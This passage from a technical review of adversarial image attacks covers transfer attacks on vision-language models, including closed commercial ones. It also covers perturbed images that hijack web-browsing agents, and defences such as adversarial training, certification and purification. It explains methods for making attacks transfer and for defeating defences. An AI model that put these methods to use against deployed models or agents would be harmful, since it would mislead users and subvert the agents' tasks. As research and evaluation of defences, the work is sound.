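| DINOv2-B | 19.2% | 19.6% |

Both attacks' success rates fell by about 18 points when a smaller CLIP model replaced LLaVA's own encoder. The paper gives no error rate for captions of clean images, so the lowest success rates may include ordinary captioning mistakes.

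A matching encoder does not guarantee success. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use CLIP ViT-L/14, but GDA's success rate was 99.8% on OpenFlamingo, 44 percentage points higher than on LLaVA. The parts after the encoder must account for much of this gap. OpenFlamingo may also be a weaker model, since it misclassified 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.2% for LLaVA. On four open models with other encoders, GDA's success rates ranged from 33.2% to 41.2%.

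Zhang and colleagues attribute poor transfer to models relying on different parts of an image. For each model, they selected the 20% of patches with the highest importance scores. They then compared pairs of models by dividing the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. The result for LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14 was 0.112. Two random selections of 20% would give about 0.111 (4% of patches in both, 36% in at least one), so the overlap was about what chance would produce.

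This result does not fit their explanation well. CLIP ViT-L/14 is LLaVA's own encoder and was by far the best surrogate for attacking it, even though the two importance maps had almost nothing in common. The maps therefore do not capture what makes an encoder a good surrogate.

A map of the patches that best match a caption of the image did better, overlapping LLaVA's map by 0.223. GDA concentrates its perturbation on such patches. Its budget of 8/255 is an average over the image, and its formula allows larger changes where the caption matches. If the matching patches evenly cover a quarter of the image, the limit is about 27/255 there and less than 2/255 elsewhere. Spreading the budget evenly cut GDA's success rate to 48.8% on LLaVA and 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL, close to VT-Attack's 46.0% and 31.4%. Most of GDA's advantage on these models thus came from making larger changes in fewer places,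 although its images were slightly closer to the originals as measured by LPIPS.

Using several surrogates made a bigger difference. With one surrogate, GDA reached at most about 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, even at 16/255. With three CLIP encoders and random resizing, it reached 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. As with ImageNet classifiers, much of the failure to transfer seems to come from overfitting the perturbation to one network.

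### Shared inputs and private representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer a more general explanation for why some attacks transfer and others do not. Their argument has four premises:

1. Models trained on similar data for similar tasks learn similar functions from inputs to outputs, even if their internal representations differ.
2. A perturbation of the input acts on this shared function, so it can affect other models in the same way.
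3. A perturbation of one model's internal vectors has no fixed meaning in another model, unless the two models' representations are aligned.
4. A language model treats text as its data, while an image reaches it as a set of vectors from an encoder and projection. Perturbing the image is therefore like perturbing the language model's internal vectors.

It would follow that images fitted to one vision-language model should fail on others unless the models represent images in nearly the same way.

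In the mathematical example, one network computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input and w is a list of weights. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any perturbation of the input changes both outputs by the same amount.

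Adding a vector δ to the representation instead changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ). For example, suppose the first network stores how dog-like an image is in the first entry of its representation and the image's brightness in the second entry, while the other network stores them in the reverse order. Adding 0.5 to the first entry raises the dog score in the first network but only the brightness in the other.

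If Q is a random rotation or reflection and δ is the best attack on the first network, the second network's output changes by a fraction R of the intended amount. R is symmetric around zero, with a typical size of about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of entries in the representation. Each of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual tokens has 3,584 entries, which gives a typical size of 0.013, so about 1% of the effect would carry over. The chance of even a tenth carrying over is less than one in ten million.

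Input perturbations transfer perfectly in this example because the two networks compute exactly the same function. Real networks compute only similar functions, so an input perturbation can fool one network and no others, as Nakkiran's did. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

### Testing the hypothesis

Gupta and colleagues first tested the idea on ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They took 20 CIFAR-10 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network give all of them a chosen label. Perturbations added to the images worked almost as well on new networks as on the ones they were built for. Perturbations added to the output of a hidden layer mostly failed on new networks, though those at the first layer occasionally transferred. Using up to seven networks to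 build a perturbation made no clear difference.

The limits on these perturbations ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as they usually do, even the smallest limit allowed changes of 64 brightness steps. The input perturbations may therefore have transferred partly because they added visible features of the chosen class.

The other experiments used attacks on safety training. Vectors fitted to one language model's internal representation almost never worked on models from other developers, but they did transfer among 13 versions of a single Llama model that differed in the amount and kind of further training.

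The average cosine between two models' internal vectors for the same text was above 0.9 for the Llama versions and below 0.05 for independent models. Yet some independent pairs scored as high as 0.99 on CKA, a similarity measure that ignores rotations. Such pairs are close to the mathematical example, since they arrange their representations in much the same way but use different coordinates. This is good evidence that attacks on internal vectors need aligned coordinates.

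The evidence from vision-language models is less clear. In tests on 16 open models, text attacks built on two models always transferred to some of the others and never to the rest. Transfer was better between models that shared a language model. Perturbations also transferred when they were applied directly to the vectors entering the language model, bypassing the encoder and projection. According to the paper's abstract, this happened because the models' representations were aligned after the projection, but no pair of models had similar representations there when measured. The body of the paper instead suggests that the language models were similar enough for the perturbations to transfer, and that the projections had prevented image attacks from transferring.

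### Does the hypothesis fit embedding matching?

Embedding-matching attacks on closed models also perturb images to match the representations of public encoders. If every image perturbation behaved like a change to a model's internal vectors, these attacks should have failed on models with different representations.

The mathematical example shows why they need not fail. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph x until its representation equals that of a target image xₜ, so φ(x + δ) = φ(xₜ). Multiplying both sides by Q⁻¹ gives

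Q⁻¹φ(x + δ) = Q⁻¹φ(xₜ),

so the second network also represents the two images identically, whatever Q is. The attacker changes pixels, which each network then converts into its own coordinates. The networks only have to agree on which images are alike.

By the same reasoning, an image that forces a fixed reply should also transfer, because every change to the input transfers in this example. The example therefore cannot explain why such images fail to transfer. The explanation has to come from the least certain of the four premises, that images act on a language model like internal vectors.

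A more modest explanation for both results is that training makes models agree about ordinary pictures but gives them little reason to respond in the same way to visual tokens that no ordinary picture produces. Embedding matching moves a photograph towards the representation of an ordinary picture, so other models are likely to agree about what it shows. Forcing a model to give a set reply may require the unusual tokens. The faint shapes of target images in M-Attack's perturbations support this account, but none of these experiments tests it directly.

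The failures may have other causes. Gupta and colleagues point out that the failed images had to work for many requests and override the user's instructions, while some successful attacks had a narrower goal. They say it is unclear which differences matter. They also tested only models that attach a separate image encoder to a language model, whereas they say most of the largest commercial models learn from images and text together.

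Embedding matching can also fail. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, optimised images towards a text description on six encoders and tested whether independent models could recognise the target. For ordinary CLIP, an image's gain in similarity to the target on the attacked encoder did not predict how well other models recognised the target. Images optimised on encoders trained to resist perturbations were much more recognisable, and their similarity gains correlated moderately with recognition (0.24 to 0.51). But none of the encoders yielded images that reached the paper's reference level of recognisability, which was based on an equal blend with a real picture of the target.

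Ordinary encoders sometimes differ in which images they represent as similar, so a perturbation optimized on one encoder may only exploit that encoder's quirks. Attacks on closed models reduce this problem by using several encoders and random crops.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models may develop increasingly similar representations, which could make all these attacks transfer better. M-Attack's results on newer closed models are mixed and so far show no general improvement in transfer.

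### Agents that act on what they see

A vision-language model can also control a web browser, looking at each page and choosing what to click or type. An attacker who can upload a picture to an online shop or forum may be able to influence what the model does, as well as what it writes.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (2024) introduced 200 tasks for testing attacks on agents in VisualWebArena, a set of working websites for evaluating agents. Each task has a user goal and a different attacker goal. The researchers chose tasks that an agent could complete without an attack, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent achieved the attacker's goal. This is stricter than checking whether a model misdescribes an image, because the wrong description must also lead to a particular action.

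*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a 67% attack success rate for this work, using imperceptible perturbations to less than 5% of a page's pixels. In some configurations, agents that reviewed their own steps or searched through several plans were easier to attack, perhaps because the perturbed image had more chances to influence their decisions.

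The survey lists both white-box gradients and transfer from a surrogate as methods for this type of attack, but does not link the 67% to either. The figure therefore does not show that an attacker could do as well without access to any of the agent's models.

An attacker may also need to know what the rest of the page looks like. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) makes its main comparison with earlier attacks on the same page renderings used to optimise the images, and tests unfamiliar pages separately. An attacker who uploads a picture to a real site usually cannot control its size or what appears around it, so the image also has to transfer across page layouts.

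The same paper describes runs of SeeAct, an agent that operates websites from screenshots, on full tasks across 13 websites. The perturbed image appeared at one decision point in each run. The attack worked least often on sites for home services, where pages tend to show many small thumbnails. Requests on those sites also often depend on written details, such as whether a babysitter has experience, so the agent has less reason to choose by the picture.

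## Defences and how robustness is tested

To show that a defence fails, an attacker needs only one perturbation that works. The defender has to show that no perturbation within the budget works. The standard measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of test images for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the classifier, y is the true label and ε is the budget.

Nobody can check every perturbation δ for a large network, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may miss perturbations that would fool the network. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly and an attack fools it on 40 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 50%. If a second attack fools it on 10 of the remaining 50 images, the upper bound drops to 40%. Many published defences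 have lost most of their reported robustness when somebody tried a better attack.

### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. Szegedy's group tried this in 2013, but their search was too slow to run throughout training. The fast gradient sign method made it practical. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to minimise

½J(x, y) + ½J(x + ε sign(∇J(x, y)), y),

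which gives equal weight to the loss on each clean image and on its altered version. They computed new perturbations as the weights changed, so the network always trained against its current weaknesses.

On MNIST with ε = 0.25, adversarial training cut a maxout network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples. Adversarial training also reduced the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an adversarial example, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

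For a linear classifier, the effect of this training has an exact formula. Let the two labels be y = 1 and y = −1, and let the score be w·x + b. The worst perturbation lowers y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' magnitudes, so training minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

If a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and an attacker can change each input value by up to ε = 0.04, the attack can shift the classifier's score by at most ε‖w‖₁ = 0.14. The classifier withstands every such attack on an image only if it gets that image right by a margin of more than 0.14. Relying on many faint patterns makes ‖w‖₁ large, which raises the required margin. Training against these attacks therefore favours patterns that a small perturbation cannot reverse.

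The 17.9% error rate was measured only with single-step attacks on the network's own gradients. The transferred examples, built on the undefended network, caused slightly more errors (19.6%), even though an attacker with full access to a model should never do worse than one without it. The gap is small, but it suggests that the single-step attack missed some adversarial examples.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the single step with a much stronger attack. They wrote the defender's problem as

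min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss and E is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attacker produces. At each training step, projected gradient descent perturbs the images against the current network, and the network then updates its weights to reduce its loss on them.

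If a network's loss were low even under the allowed perturbation that raises it most, no allowed perturbation could fool the network. Projected gradient descent searches for that perturbation but isn't guaranteed to find it. To see how close it comes, the researchers started the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will do much better, though they accept that isolated, more damaging perturbations could exist.

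"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) reports that its best MNIST network was more than 89% accurate against the strongest attacks tested, and its CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate. Against adversarial examples transferred from other models, accuracy was over 95% on MNIST and 64% on CIFAR-10. Networks also had to be considerably larger to resist attacks than to classify clean images.

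This robustness reduces accuracy on clean images, by about four percentage points in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Ilyas and colleagues. It also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training, which is why Gilmer and colleagues could defeat the MNIST defence by changing only the background.

### Gradient masking

A defence can also score well by making adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows it fails. A slightly larger change can still alter the rounded image and fool the network. This problem, called gradient masking, also affected the digit network that Papernot and colleagues trained on weak adversarial examples. Attacks using the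 network's own gradients fooled it 10% of the time, compared with 39% for examples from a surrogate model.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to resist white-box attacks, and seven relied on gradient masking. The researchers developed a way around each of its causes:

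- Some defences include a step with no useful slope, such as rounding. If the step's output is close to its input, the attacker can run it normally but pretend, when computing the gradient, that it returned the input unchanged.
- Randomised defences give a different gradient each time. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, using the fact that ∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] for a random transformation t.
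- Some defences pass the image through a long chain of computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables that avoid the chain.

These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh, cutting it to 55%, all within the perturbation budgets that the defences' designers had chosen. Mądry's adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not mask gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. The other, a variant of adversarial training, kept 15% at half that budget.

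### Transfer as a test

Researchers can use transferred examples to check whether the direct attacks in an evaluation are strong enough. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, including building examples on another model. If transferred examples fool a defended model more often than direct attacks do, the direct attacks must be missing perturbations that would fool it. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that high accuracy under white-box attack combined with low accuracy under black-box attack is a strong sign of gradient masking. If accuracy under black-box attack is only somewhat lower than expected, the defence may combine masking with some real improvement.

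Athalye and colleagues list four further warning signs:

- a single-step attack beats a many-step one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success rate;
- an attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

The last sign is suspicious because an unlimited attacker could simply replace the picture with one of something else.

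These signs are evidence of gradient obfuscation, but a defence that shows none of them may still have it. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that other researchers nonetheless began treating it as a sufficient test. They argue that it isn't, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network.

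A transfer test can also fail because the surrogate is a poor match for the defended model. In *Stochastic Substitute Training*, Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018) built a better-matched surrogate, assuming the attacker can see the defended model's logits. They added different amounts of random noise to the images they wanted to alter, recorded the defended model's logits for each noisy copy, and trained a surrogate to reproduce them. The surrogate learned how the defended model's scores change around each image, even where the label stays the same. Since the surrogate had ordinary gradients, they could attack it with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

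The resulting examples got past two defences meant to harden a classifier and two meant to detect adversarial inputs. Hashemi and colleagues found that testing with two older black-box attacks had overstated how robust these defences were. Assuming that an attacker can see the model's logits is generous for a commercial service, but reasonable when testing a defence.

### A standard set of attacks

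When researchers choose and tune the attacks on their own defences, a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), removes most of that choice by running four attacks with fixed settings. It counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent with different losses. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so masking the gradients does not stop it.

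A network that multiplies all its logits by 100 gives the same labels with far more confidence, which flattens the usual loss and leaves almost no gradient. AutoAttack's second loss avoids this form of masking by using a ratio of differences between logits. If the three highest logits are 10, 6 and 2, the ratio is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5 both before and after the multiplication.

Using several attacks matters because an attack that usually works can fail badly on a particular model. Even if two attacks have the same success rate, they may fool the model on different images, so combining them can give a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy.

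The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare defences. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard had more than 120 defended models by that year and listed both the AutoAttack result and the best known estimate for each. Listing both is sensible because a fixed set of attacks can't account for every defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark, and cites a checklist by Carlini and colleagues that also calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence. A good AutoAttack score is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement.

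### Certified robustness

A certificate avoids this problem by proving that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's answer. The bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed for AlexNet gives certificates, but only for perturbations much too small to matter. Randomised smoothing changes the classifier so that larger perturbations can be certified. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original network on all of them, and returns the most common label.

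Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this procedure. In its simplest form, if the network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p, and p is above ½, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. Moving the image by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d/σ standard deviations, which can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most d/σ. The label keeps its majority as long as the result stays above zero.

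With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The guarantee holds for every possible attack within that radius.

Cohen and colleagues certified the correct label for 49% of ImageNet images at an L2 radius of 0.5. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised this to 56% by adding adversarial training. The radius is small for images of this size. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 changes each value by about a third of a brightness step. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm 24 times as large.

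Increasing σ or p would enlarge the radius, but both soon reach practical limits. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically changes each pixel value by a large part of the brightness range, and adding more makes the network less accurate, which lowers p. Raising p enlarges the radius only slowly. At σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 for p = 0.9, 1.16 for p = 0.99 and 1.55 for p = 0.999. The defender must also estimate p from a limited number of noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

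*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) reports that several papers have found further limits to smoothing. It also notes that the usual Gaussian noise certifies robustness only to L2 perturbations, though other researchers have worked on certificates for other shapes.

### Robust encoders for vision-language models

A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, but a defender can apply the same min-max idea to its image encoder. If E is the original encoder and E′ is a copy to be made robust, training solves

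min over E′ of the average of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x)‖².

The new encoder learns to map a perturbed image to the embedding that the original encoder gave the clean image. Because the target embeddings stay the same, the language model can use the new encoder without retraining. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's encoder this way in 2024, using perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255.

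These budgets are relevant to white-box attacks on open models, which can succeed with perturbations this small. They are less relevant to transfer attacks on closed models, which usually use a budget of 16/255 and succeed much less often at 4/255. To help much against transfer attacks, a robust encoder would have to withstand perturbations several times larger than those it was trained on, or be trained on larger ones, which would probably reduce its accuracy on clean images further.

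### Cleaning the image first

Purification is an attempt to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the model. One method is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and takes little compute. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, ideally along with the perturbation.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, tested both methods on four open vision-language models. All the attacks built their images using other encoders. The team's own attack, PRAF-Attack, matches features from the encoders' middle and final layers, and starts with a coarse version of the target image before adding detail. The table gives average success rates at a similarity threshold of 0.5.

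| Attack | No defence | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM | 25.5% | 20.8% | 14.5% |
| M-Attack | 60.7% | 40.8% | 13.8% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 77.6% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| MPCAttack | 81.8% | 67.8% | 37.9% |
| PRAF-Attack | 88.6% | 70.1% | 42.7% |

DiffPure was much more effective than the other defence, but the newer attacks held up better against it. It cut M-Attack's success rate by more than three-quarters but PRAF-Attack's by only about half. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their attack building large structures from the target into the image, whereas older attacks depend more on fine detail. AdvDiffVLM, which, like DiffPure, uses a diffusion model, lost the smallest share of its success, but it was also the least successful attack without the defence.

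None of these attacks used the target's gradients, so gradient masking can't explain the lower success rates. But the attacks also didn't account for the purifier. DiffPure is random and involves a long chain of computations, and Athalye and colleagues found ways to work around both properties in 2018. An attacker who expected DiffPure could include a purifier when building the image. The defence also counts as successful when the model describes neither the original picture nor the target, so a failed attack doesn't mean that the defence restored the right answer.

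Simple filters did less to protect closed models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy ran images from their VISTA attack through several filters before giving them to GPT-4o and GPT-5. They used a similarity threshold of 0.3 and only 50 images, so each image accounts for two percentage points.

| Filter | Attack success on GPT-4o | Attack success on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% |
| JPEG, three quality levels | 90–94% | 90–96% |
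| Resizing, two sizes | 90–92% | 94–96% |
| Gaussian noise | 68% | 68% |
| Median filter | 78% | 64% |
| Averaging neighbouring pixels | 62% | 56% |

JPEG compression made almost no difference here, although it lowered every attack's success in the tests on open models. The looser threshold may partly explain this, since a description can differ somewhat from the target and still score above 0.3. Averaging worked best, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded against it, and it blurs detail that the model needs for ordinary images.

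Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered images by hand to the public websites for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and report that 92% succeeded. Any processing on those sites evidently failed to stop most of these images. But the rate probably overstates how well the attack works on new images, because the researchers selected which images to upload, and the same version of the attack averaged 79% across the three models in the main tests.

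### Is robustness still well defined?

In 2025, Rando and colleagues argued that the shift to language models had left research on adversarial attacks with problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the small-perturbation problem, on which progress had already been slow.

In evaluations of vision-language models, the measured success of an attack depends heavily on the similarity threshold. When Wang and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, PRAF-Attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 20.6% on GPT-4o and from 60.8% to 3.0% on GPT-5.4. A defence that halved the success rate at one threshold might look almost perfect at another. Closed models are also harder to evaluate, because outsiders cannot run white-box attacks on them and so cannot make the comparison that exposes gradient masking.

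The argument is weaker for perturbed images than for text attacks. An image attack can still have an exact budget, and researchers can avoid using a judge by asking questions with a single correct answer, such as how many people are in the picture. Such a test would measure robust accuracy in the original sense, though only for the questions it includes.
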